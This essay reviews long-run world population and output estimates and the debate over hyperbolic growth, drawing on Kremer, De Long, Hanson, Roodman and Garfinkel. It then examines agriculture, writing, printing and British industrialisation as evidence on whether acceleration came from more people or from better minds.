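In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer compiled a series of world population estimates from 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. He took most of the recent figures from the United Nations. For 10,000 BC to 1900 he relied on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), in which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones added up regional estimates. Their figures after 200 BC are based mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and the older ones on archaeology and anthropology. The series has three figures for the 990,000 years before 10,000 BC, all from a 1960 magazine article by Edward Deevey.

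McEvedy and Jones were candid about their figures for the early periods. They wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky", then added "Well, not often", in a passage quoted on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The atlas's figure for the time of Christ is 170 million people, while the rival estimates in Kremer's appendix are 133 million (Deevey), 256 million (Colin Clark) and 300 million (the midpoint of John Durand's range).

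In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), Brad De Long estimated world output by multiplying Kremer's population figures by income per head. For the years since 1820, he used income estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. No comparable estimates existed for earlier dates, so he worked out incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, and De Long assumed that this relation had always held.

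His output figures before 1820 are therefore population figures in another form. The method also assumes that a population that has stopped growing is poor. His preferred series puts the lowest income of the million years in 1300, at $89 a head, slightly below the figure for *Homo erectus*. In Kremer's table, population was flat in the thirteenth century and fell in the fourteenth, but deaths from the Black Death were not caused by incomes that low.

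De Long also multiplied growth in income since 1800 by four, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary, because most of what people buy today did not exist then. With this adjustment, world output grew about 2,200-fold between the year 1 and 2000, compared with about 560-fold without it.

Because the compilers borrow from one another, agreement between their series is weak evidence that they are accurate. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces some of the borrowing. Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for everything before 1500, and De Long built on Kremer, who had used the same atlas. De Long himself says that the closeness of the population estimates does not mean they are correct, "just that they are the same".

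Kremer considered whether the compilers had a theory like his in mind when they filled the gaps. He found that McEvedy and Jones, if anything, had the opposite theory, in which population jumps after a great invention and then levels off. He also pointed out that a large percentage error in a prehistoric growth rate is tiny in absolute terms, since population hardly grew in the Old Stone Age whether the rate was 0.0004 or 0.001 percent a year.

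### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer's model combines two older ideas. Thomas Malthus held that when people have more than they need to keep their numbers steady, the population grows until the surplus is gone. The twentieth-century economist Simon Kuznets thought that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

The model starts with output on a fixed amount of land:

output = *A* × *p*^(2/3)

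Here *A* is the level of technology and *p* is the population. The exponent is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Kremer doesn't fix the exponent's value, but uses two-thirds in his examples. With that value, dividing by *p* gives an income per head of *A* / *p*^(1/3).

Suppose a better plough improves technology by 10 percent. Income rises at first, and the population then grows until income is back where it was. This requires *p*^(1/3) to rise by 10 percent too, so the population rises by about 33 percent. For small changes, population grows three times as fast as technology.

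The next step concerns invention. An idea costs the same to find however many people use it, and one person's use of it leaves none the less for others. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of being "lucky or smart enough" to find one, whatever the size of the population. The growth rate of technology is then *g* × *p*, where *g* is the research productivity of one person. Putting the two steps together gives

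growth rate of population = 3 × *g* × *p*

This is the same hyperbola as in the doomsday equation, but here the model explains its shape. In Kremer's simplest regression, the growth rate rises by 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people. At that rate, a population of 100 million takes about 950 years to double. The next doubling takes about 480 years and the one after that about 240. Because *g* stays constant, the acceleration comes entirely from the growing number of people.

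China and India had enormous populations for centuries but did not lead the world in invention in modern times, which is a difficulty for Kremer's model. Kremer replies that poverty may lower research productivity, so a populous poor country could invent less than a rich one. The long-run relation between population and invention still holds in his model, because population grows as a result of better technology and income per head therefore does not fall as numbers rise. He also notes that the model concerns people who can learn from each other. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use inventions from at least as many people.

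Population explains 92 percent of the variation in growth rates in that regression, but the last few points dominate the result because both quantities rise steeply near the end. When Kremer gave more weight to the long early periods, the figure fell to 62 percent, though the slope barely changed. Population estimates by Deevey, Clark and Durand also gave positive slopes, but Durand's series has only five growth rates.

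### Regions cut off by rising seas

Because there is only one world history, nobody can observe what would have happened with fewer people. As a partial substitute, Kremer compared regions that were separated at the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and their technology should have advanced faster.

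By 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, with their farming, cities and calendars, and then by mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

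Kremer also used the model to predict population density. He fitted its one unknown to the Old World and computed the rest.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500, estimated | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

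The prediction fits Australia and Tasmania well, but the Americas had more than six times as many people as predicted. To match the Old World, Kremer also needed an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in his regressions. He attributes some of this to poor data and to differences in land and in dates of separation.

The ranking is the better evidence, but it is limited because it is only one ordering of five regions, and a large landmass has advantages besides more inventors, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Still, the order can be explained without assuming that the peoples of these regions differed in ability, a point the world totals leave open.

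### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used nearly the same data to describe all of history as a few periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He began with De Long's output series but replaced Deevey's prehistoric figures with later estimates from genetics, which start with about 10,000 people two million years ago.

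Hanson joined two periods with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *x* and *y* are the outputs of the old and new ways of growing. A large *a* makes the change abrupt, and an *a* close to zero makes it very slow. The fitted value of *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He interprets this to mean that farmers competed with hunters for the same land, while farming and industry complemented each other.

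| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The mode listed before hunting is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. Hanson concedes that brain size cannot be compared directly with output. Without the brain-growth mode, the table contains two jumps.

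The odd-looking date of 2020 for industry follows from the slow transition. On this fit, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years in 2000 and was still speeding up towards doubling every six. A simpler version, a sum of exponentials, needs four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the 58-year term, which seems only to smooth the transition into the industrial age.

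Hanson inferred the size of the next jump from the size of past ones. If another transition comes and resembles one of the earlier ones, the new doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. (Hanson refers to days in the abstract of his final version.) The date is much less certain. If the industrial mode multiplies output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he made the calculation. The simpler version gives 1963, 2032 or 2066.

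The close agreement between the three figures in weeks is therefore weak evidence. Two or three jumps are a tiny sample, and the industrial doubling time that Hanson divides by itself comes from the fit. His curves miss the data by less than 2 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, but they have eight adjustable numbers rather than two or three.

Hanson's account of what changes at a transition is more useful here than his extrapolation. In his account, a small sector grows quickly inside the old economy, usually until the size of that economy holds it back. Very rarely, the sector transforms the economy, which then grows at the sector's pace. For industry, he tentatively proposes that this sector was science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. On this view, a network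 of specialists who exchanged findings replaced the slow spread of seeds and tools. Better circulation of knowledge would produce more ideas per hour of thinking without any change in the thinkers.

### Roodman's random shocks

Kremer treated each deviation from the curve as a separate error, but a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which then changes all later growth. This flaw matters when observations are decades apart at one end of the data and millennia apart at the other. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, modelled such shocks as part of the growth process, using mathematics that financial economists had developed for share prices. He fitted his equation to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019.

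Without the shocks and a small term for steady depreciation, the equation is

growth rate of output = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. With any *B* above 0, the curve reaches infinity in finite time. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. (Kremer's rule for population corresponds to a *B* of 1, where the growth rate doubles as well.)

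Chance makes a large difference to when the economy explodes in Roodman's model. He ran the fitted equation forward many times from the output of 10,000 BC. In one run the economy exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it had not done so by AD 5000. The median date was 1527. Starting from 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that the explosion never comes was about 1 in 10^69, though Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the explosion merely possible.

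This figure describes the equation but does not test it. By a rough check, world output was already growing much more slowly in 2019 than the equation implies. On a smooth curve of this kind, the number of years until output becomes infinite equals 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.6 percent a year, which leaves about 50 years. For only 28 years to be left, growth in 2019 would have had to exceed 6 percent.

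Roodman tested for such drift and reported the results for Open Philanthropy. For each date, he fitted his equation only to the earlier data, then compared the actual figure with simulated histories. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the growth leading up to them. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and that his equation was not flexible enough to accommodate the Industrial Revolution.

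Roodman's theoretical argument does not depend on the fit. Standard economic growth models produce steady growth because they assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. When Roodman let output feed back into every input, including technology, the economy almost always exploded or decayed instead of growing steadily. His example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. After one generation of investment there are two units of each, and output is 4, because twice the labour, capital and skills give twice the output and twice the technology doubles it again. Investment is now four times as large, so each input grows from 2 to 6 and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

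### One acceleration or a few jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth was hyperbolic before industrialisation. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Better-founded series, including archaeologists' estimates from radiocarbon dates, are weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. He thinks a single change in the growth rate, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, fits the data at least as well. He also suspects that Kremer's model overstates innovation's role in early growth.

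The evidence for an early acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. According to Kremer, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600, so the rate seems to double long before there were factories. But if 255 million people were alive in the year 1, instead of Kremer's 170 million, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.047 percent. With Durand's estimate of 300 million, growth is slower after the year 1 than before it.

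Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted this point in the discussion below Garfinkel's summary, but argued that removing the doubtful figures takes away only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. The contrast between prehistory and the farming age remains, as does the much better documented acceleration since 1500. Three exponentials fit the centuries after 1500 badly, even though they have more adjustable numbers and so should fit better. He also thought it inconsistent to reject the ancient figures as guesswork while keeping the idea of separate revolutions, which rests on similar guesswork. He found a real jump more plausible for farming, because a growing supply of produced food could overtake a roughly constant supply of found food. For industry, he knew of too many explanations, none of them compelling.

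Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to size, which means a *B* of 1. Growth is superexponential, and still reaches infinity, at any *B* above 0, so evidence against 1 is not evidence against a singularity. Roodman is right, but the early data still do not clearly support a singularity. When Garfinkel estimated *B* for population up to 1700, he got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0 and ends just below Roodman's estimate.

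Roodman also objected that a model can be tested against data only if it specifies how its errors should behave. Otherwise any curve, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, fits any data, because every miss can be counted as random error. If someone fits a levelling curve to population and every figure after 1950 lies above it, the errors are not random and the curve has the wrong shape. Without such a specification, readers can compare growth modes with hyperbolas only by impression. Roodman nevertheless found it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, and his own results for 1820 to 1913 suggest that it did.

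Hanson's growth modes could lead to a singularity, as a hyperbola does. Roodman notes that this would happen if the modes kept following one another, each shorter than the last. Garfinkel's single change does not imply one, because one change does not establish a pattern.

In Yakovenko's refit, hyperbolic growth begins only around 1700, so Garfinkel is right that the farming millennia do not fit the hyperbola. But growth kept accelerating from 1700 until the late twentieth century, so the change was more than a step from one steady rate to another. The late start is hard to reconcile with Kremer's simplest model, in which the same rule should have held all along. Something other than the number of people may have changed in the last few centuries, such as how many of them worked on inventions or how well they shared results.

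### Why the acceleration stopped

The acceleration did not last, whatever its shape before 1900. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post by Christiano, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 1, using De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods.

| Doubling complete by | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
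| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, plots the doubling times against the years remaining until 2020. On logarithmic scales, the points form an almost straight line towards a doubling time of zero early in this century, but they depart from it after about 1960.

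Alexander argues that Kremer's loop broke at one step. More people still had more ideas, and more ideas still made the world richer, but people no longer had more children as they got richer. The average number of births per woman fell from 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

Kremer had built this ending into a fuller version of his model. At low incomes, extra income means that more children survive. At high incomes, families choose to have fewer children because parents' time is worth more and education costs more. For most of history, technology improved so slowly that births could keep up and income hardly moved. Invention eventually sped up until even the fastest population growth could not keep pace. Income per head then rose, and past a certain level of income, population growth fell. The acceleration therefore ended through the same feedback that had produced it, without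 famine or exhausted resources.

Limits on human reproduction would soon have ended the acceleration in any case. According to *Historical economic growth trends*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. World output was already doubling that quickly by 1975.

The timing does not fully fit this account. A drop in births in 1965 would not reduce the number of inventors until about 1990, and world population also stayed above the doomsday curve until around that time. Yet the doubling time of output had stopped shrinking by the 1970s, so a shortage of people cannot have been the first cause. Growth in the decades after the war included a good deal of catching up by poorer countries, and that kind of growth slows as they approach the leaders. The account also has difficulty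 explaining the United States. Roodman points out that its population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per head grew at a steady rate of about 1.7 percent. However, Americans could use inventions from elsewhere, and the number of people who do research can grow when the population does not.

### What the totals leave open about minds

Kremer's *g*, the research productivity of one person, combines almost all the factors that this report needs to separate. It is the share of people who work on inventions, multiplied by the speed at which they think and by their ideas per hour of thinking. Kremer holds *g* constant and gets a good fit, so the data can be explained without any change in people's minds, although such changes may have occurred.

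Different histories of invention can produce identical population curves. Suppose that population and its growth rate both rise tenfold. Ten times as many people may have been producing ideas at the old rate per person. Alternatively, half of the larger population's effort may have gone into reinventing what others had already found, while each person became twice as able or thought twice as fast.

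Kremer met this problem in a more general version of his model, which he took from the economist Charles Jones:

new technology per year = *g* × *p*^ψ × *A*^φ

The exponent ψ determines whether twice as many people produce twice as much research, and φ determines how much existing knowledge helps with the next discovery. Many pairs of values give the same population curve. In one of them, with ψ at 0 and φ at about 4, the number of people makes no difference and technology accelerates by itself. Kremer needed evidence from outside the long-run data to reject this pair. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the war, which under these values should have made it improve eight times as fast, but no such acceleration occurred.

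By adding modern growth rates, he could estimate both exponents, and got 6/5 for ψ and 2/5 for φ. A ψ above 1 means that each person contributes more when there are more people. Between 10,000 BC and 1960 population grew about 750-fold, and 750^(1/5) is nearly 4. On these estimates, one person's contribution to invention almost quadrupled, not counting the help from stored knowledge. Kuznets had suggested that this could happen because large populations allow closer intellectual contact and more specialisation. But the estimate would be the same if people had instead become more able. It is also fragile, because it assumes that population growth of 1 percent a year and technological growth of 2 percent are permanent.

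*Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins 2013) starts from Kremer's two assumptions and also lets people's capacity to innovate evolve. This kind of model can also produce faster-than-exponential population growth, so we can't use the shape of the curve to choose between it and Kremer's.

The isolated regions and the slowdown after 1960 are somewhat stronger evidence than the curve that the acceleration came from having more people. Technology advanced less in the regions with fewer people, and the acceleration ended within a generation or so once births stopped rising with income. If minds had been getting faster or more able at an ever-increasing rate, there would be no obvious reason for growth to level off then. But a slow or one-time improvement in ability would not show up in either piece of evidence.

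Longer or better series for population and output would not settle whether earlier accelerations came from faster invention, faster thinking or better thinking. Roodman's theoretical model treats the number of workers and their skills as separate variables, both of which grow as output grows. He had to merge them into one variable to fit the model to history, because no one has measured skills over twelve thousand years.

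## Agriculture, writing and industrialisation as case histories

World totals combine the number of minds, their speed and their ability in one figure. Case histories can sometimes separate the three, because archaeologists and historians know roughly what people in a particular place were doing and how many of them there were. In a few cases they also have test results. The evidence is good on how long each transition took, fair on population size, and thin on how fast or how well people thought.

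### Farming took thousands of years

The ear of a wild wheat or barley plant falls apart when ripe and scatters its grain, while that of a domesticated plant stays whole until somebody threshes it, so the domesticated plant can hardly reproduce without people. Archaeologists can tell the two apart from a fragment of the ear, because its scar is smooth in wild plants and rough in domesticated ones.

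Older accounts held that this change took 100 to 200 years. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, put it at 2,000 to 4,000 years for wheat, barley and rice, and report that plants under cultivation generally evolved no faster than wild ones. People living through such a slow change would not notice it. If the share of plants with whole ears rose from 10 to 90 percent over 2,000 harvests, the ratio of whole to shattering plants would rise 81-fold, which requires an increase of only 0.22 percent a year. Even midway, when the share changes fastest, it would rise by less than three percentage points in a farmer's fifty-year life.

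*Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) examines barley and wheat from two sites in southern Jordan. The plants at both sites were still wild in form before 8700 BC, but the cereals at one, el-Hemmeh, were domesticated by 7500–7000 BC. Some of the early barley grains were already large, which archaeologists often take as a sign of cultivation. Carbon isotopes in the grains suggest that the larger ones had simply had more water, though water explains only about a quarter of the variation in size at el-Hemmeh.

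Two snapshots at least 1,200 years apart cannot show whether the change between them was quick or slow. The case for a slow change depends on sites across the Fertile Crescent, where whole ears became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BC. *When half is more than the whole* questions how archaeologists interpret the scars, and treats larger seeds as a later improvement to already domesticated crops. The Jordanian grains support the critics at least on seed size being a poor marker of domestication. The dispute about the scars is still open, and a quicker domestication would make deliberate breeding more plausible.

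Much of plant domestication was probably unintended. People who harvest with sickles lose the grain that falls and bring home the grain that stays on the stalk, so they sow more of the second kind. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025), in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, argue that no community could have foreseen the long-term results. But rye, which began as a weed in other crops, changed faster once farmers took it up, probably because they chose what to sow. Larson and his co-authors suggest that early growers of squash in the Americas may also have picked out the less bitter fruits on purpose.

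Farming began independently in at least 11 regions, in two main periods, 12,000 to 9,000 and 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. This is the best evidence on whether farming came from a new mental ability. People in the Americas had lost contact with those in the Near East thousands of years earlier, so a new ability could not have spread between them. Whatever ability farming required must have existed long before anyone farmed. A change in circumstances, such as the warmer and steadier climate after the ice age, is a more likely trigger. However, in *Unravelling domestication*, Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) think no single cause can explain why farming began in places as different as forests, deserts and high mountains.

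### More farmers, in worse health

Archaeologists disagree about whether farming sped up population growth. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used radiocarbon dates to measure population, assuming that more people leave more material to date. From 7,900 dates, they found that the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.041 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. Early European farming populations grew at the same long-term rate.

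*Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes a comparison of 200 cemeteries in which the estimated number of births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10 with farming. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found evidence in both cemeteries and radiocarbon dates that European populations grew faster after farming arrived.

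Both findings can be right if growth came in bursts. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* sets out a two-stage theory. Cereals and settled life first raise fertility, and the population grows by 1 to 2 percent a year. Infections, earlier weaning and a poorer diet then raise the death rate until growth stops. A population that grows by 1 percent a year for two centuries ends up about seven times as large, and so does one that grows by 0.04 percent a year for 5,000 years, so an average over millennia cannot distinguish a short burst from steady growth. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, also warn that archaeological measures are too coarse to show real growth rates. Zahid and his colleagues add that growth is very sensitive to fertility, and calculate that a rise from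 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman doubles the growth rate.

Farming eventually supported far more people on the same land. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* estimates that the density of farming populations in the Near East rose from about 5.5 people per square kilometre in 6500 BC to 37.5 in 3000 BC, or only 0.055 percent a year. Growth then sped up in the age of the first cities, several thousand years after the first farmers, and density rose about fivefold within a thousand years.

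These people were no healthier than their ancestors. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reviews evidence that adult height usually fell when farming arrived, though not everywhere, and attributes the decline to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and more infection. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth, followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, combined skeletal measurements with ancient DNA and also concluded that early European farmers were probably less healthy. Height does not measure intelligence, but childhood malnutrition makes an acceleration in ability unlikely.

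### Did farming free anyone to invent?

The usual story is that farmers produced a surplus of food, which let other people spend their days on crafts, writing and science. This seems to require that an hour of farming produced more food than an hour of foraging.

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, compared the productivity of modern foragers with that of farmers who use only hand tools. He counted the hours spent grinding and husking as well as those in the field, subtracted grain kept for seed or lost in storage, and adjusted for the long wait for a harvest and the risk of relying on a few crops. Foragers were about 50 percent more productive per hour, according to the Santa Fe Institute (2011), where Bowles works. Most of the known biases favour the farmers, because modern farmers have metal tools and crops improved over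 millennia. Land shortage biases the comparison against farmers, but Bowles thinks the effect is small.

Present-day time use suggests the same. In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta hunter-gatherers*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) studied a people of the northern Philippines, some of whom now grow rice. Agriland reports that the team lived with the Agta for two years and recorded what 359 people in ten communities were doing at regular times of day. According to Rice Today, the foragers had about ten more hours of leisure a week than those who had turned to farming. Abigail Page, one of the researchers, told ZME Science that people should be really cautious about drawing conclusions about prehistory from present-day foragers. She also thinks that the Agta's leisure helps them share skills and knowledge. If so, foraging would spread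 ideas better than farming, per person.

A weaker version of the surplus story could still be true. Suppose 100 foragers each have 30 spare hours a week, and the same land later supports 1,000 farmers with 20 spare hours each. Total spare time rises from 3,000 hours to 20,000, although each person has less. Grain can also be stored, and a ruler can measure it and take a share. Specialists can then live on what others grow, even if the growers are badly off.

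Farming probably did raise the number of people who could spend their time on invention, but it did so through larger populations and taxation, and only after thousands of years. The first cities with many full-time specialists appeared in southern Mesopotamia around 3500 BC, about 3,000 years after domesticated cereals had taken over in the region. People also invented things without farming. Foragers in China were making pottery some 20,000 years ago, and the builders of the carved pillars at Göbekli Tepe in Turkey lived mainly on wild food.

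### Writing began as bookkeeping

Writing lets information outlast the person who had it, without increasing the number of people thinking. Its first users kept accounts with it. In *Before Writing* (1992), the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat traced it to small clay tokens that people in the Near East used to count goods from about 8000 BC. Around 3500 BC, officials began to seal tokens inside hollow clay balls. They first pressed the tokens into the surface so that others could read the contents without breaking the ball, and these marks made the tokens unnecessary. Many scholars accept this origin for the number signs but doubt that it explains most of the signs for words.

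Nissen, Damerow and Englund (1993), in *Archaic Bookkeeping*, analysed the earliest tablets from the Mesopotamian city of Uruk, which date from the last centuries before 3000 BC. About 85 percent are administrative records, and most of the rest are word lists, presumably for training scribes. One tablet records about 135,000 litres of barley over 37 months. Scribes began writing down connected literature only six or seven centuries later.

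The early tablets required little abstraction. The same round sign was worth ten of the basic unit when a scribe counted sheep, six when he measured grain and eighteen when he measured fields. A notation that worked for any quantity came more than a thousand years later, around 2000 BC. With it, a student could divide by looking up a reciprocal in a table and multiplying by it. As with long multiplication, the method is in the notation and the table, and anybody who learns them can use it.

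Written records can also produce knowledge that no one person could gain alone. Babylonian observers kept records of the moon and planets for about six centuries, the oldest surviving ones from 652 BC. Eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years, but many of them are not visible from any one place, so one person would see too few to be sure of the pattern. Observers with a long series of tablets could find it by patiently comparing them, without needing to be cleverer than their predecessors.

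Record-keeping of this kind does not even need a script. The Inca state ran censuses and collected tribute with knotted cords.

### Literacy without school

Some scholars make the stronger claim that writing changed how people think. The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963) that alphabetic writing helped make logic and critical history possible, because readers can compare statements side by side and notice contradictions. Goody's *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977) gave a larger role to lists and tables, which have no close equivalent in speech. Walter Ong went further in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), arguing that writing restructures consciousness.

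Ong relied partly on interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s. Luria told people that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that a certain place is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there are. Some illiterate peasants refused to say, because they had never been there. People with a little education usually gave the expected answer, but many of them also worked on the new collective farms, so Luria could not tell whether schooling or farm work had made the difference.

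The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole were able to study the effects of literacy separately from those of schooling among the Vai of north-western Liberia. The Vai have their own script, with about 200 signs for syllables, which a Vai man devised around 1830. People learn it at home from relatives or friends and use it for letters and accounts. Others learn to read Arabic, largely by memorising the Qur'an in lessons, and others learn English at government schools. Some people know two scripts, but most know none. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole compared these groups using a survey of more than 600 adults and a series of later experiments. The tasks included sorting objects, remembering lists, solving syllogisms like Luria's, and saying what would follow if everybody agreed to call the sun the moon.

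People who could read the Vai script did not reason more abstractly, sort more systematically or remember more than people who could not read at all. Schooling did improve performance on several tasks, especially when people had to explain their answers, but the advantage faded in those who had left school long ago.

Each script did improve skills close to its use. Vai readers were better at explaining a board game to someone who could not see it, which, like writing a letter, requires supplying what the other person does not know. They were also better at putting a sentence together from separately spoken syllables, as reading the script requires. People who had studied the Qur'an were better at learning a list that grew by one item at a time, much as they had memorised verses, but they had no advantage when they could recall the items in any order.

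Scribner and Cole tested people without their notebooks, so they were measuring ability in the narrow sense, and literacy alone did not raise it. Goody pointed out in *The Interface Between the Written and the Oral* (1987) that his claim was about what societies achieve over centuries with a growing store of texts, and that the Vai script had no libraries or scientific literature behind it. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes his thesis a claim about stored knowledge. The Vai results count much more heavily against Ong's version, in which writing changes the mind of the person who learns it. The effect of schooling is harder to interpret, because pupils practise explaining themselves to a questioner who already knows the answer, and most of the tests required the same skill.

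### Cities with and without presses

Printing made it easier to copy texts, as writing had made it easier to keep records. Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimate that western Europe produced about three million books in 1550, more than all the manuscripts produced there in the whole fourteenth century.

Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) estimates the effect of the printing press on city growth. Cities that got a press between 1450 and 1500 grew about 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without one. Printers might have chosen towns that were about to grow, but the cities with presses had not been growing faster beforehand. As a further check, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had kept his methods secret and from which his former workers spread them. Cities closer to Mainz tended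 to get presses sooner for reasons that had little to do with their prospects, and the estimated effect of printing remained large.

Dittmar measured population, and sixteenth-century cities grew mainly because people moved to them. The result therefore shows that presses made cities more attractive or more prosperous, perhaps because merchants could buy manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping. Other towns may have lost some of what these cities gained, and population growth does not measure invention. If printing raised the rate of invention, it presumably did so by letting more people build on what others had already worked out.

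### Britain's gradual revolution

Industrialisation was much quicker than the shift to farming, but it still took longer than a lifetime. De Long (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, accepts Shalizi's claim and dates the real singularity from 1776 to 1914, or about five generations. He says that before 1800, it took something like 500 years for the way people made a living to change much.

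Economic historians have repeatedly lowered their estimates of British growth. Deane and Cole (1962), in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959*, estimated that national output rose by about 3 percent a year between 1801 and 1831, and Nicholas Crafts lowered this to about 2 percent in 1985. Broadberry and colleagues (2011), in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, estimate that income per head grew by 0.20 percent a year in England from 1270 to 1700, and by 0.48 percent a year in Britain from 1700 to 1870, a rate at which it doubles in 144 years.

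*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) dates the start even earlier. It finds no growth in English productivity before 1600, then growth of about 2 percent per decade until 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) takes no considered view on whether the change broke with the longer trend. But national averages hide large differences between industries. Cotton spinning changed radically within two generations, while most people still worked in trades that had hardly changed.

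England's population grew from nearly 6 million in 1750 to nearly 17 million in 1851, but invention seems to have risen faster. The English authorities granted about 90 patents in the 1750s and about 920 in the first decade of the nineteenth century. The population grew by about half between those decades, so patents per head rose more than sixfold. But Christine MacLeod warns in *Inventing the Industrial Revolution* (1988) that people also changed how they used the patent system, so part of the rise may not reflect more invention. The rest could come from a larger share of people working on inventions or from more ideas per hour, and patent counts cannot separate these.

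Mass education does not explain England's industrialisation well, because the share of English bridegrooms who could sign their names rose only from around 60 percent in the 1750s to about two-thirds by 1840.

### Knowledge, coal and wages

The leading explanations differ on what changed, and each of them implies a different answer about minds.

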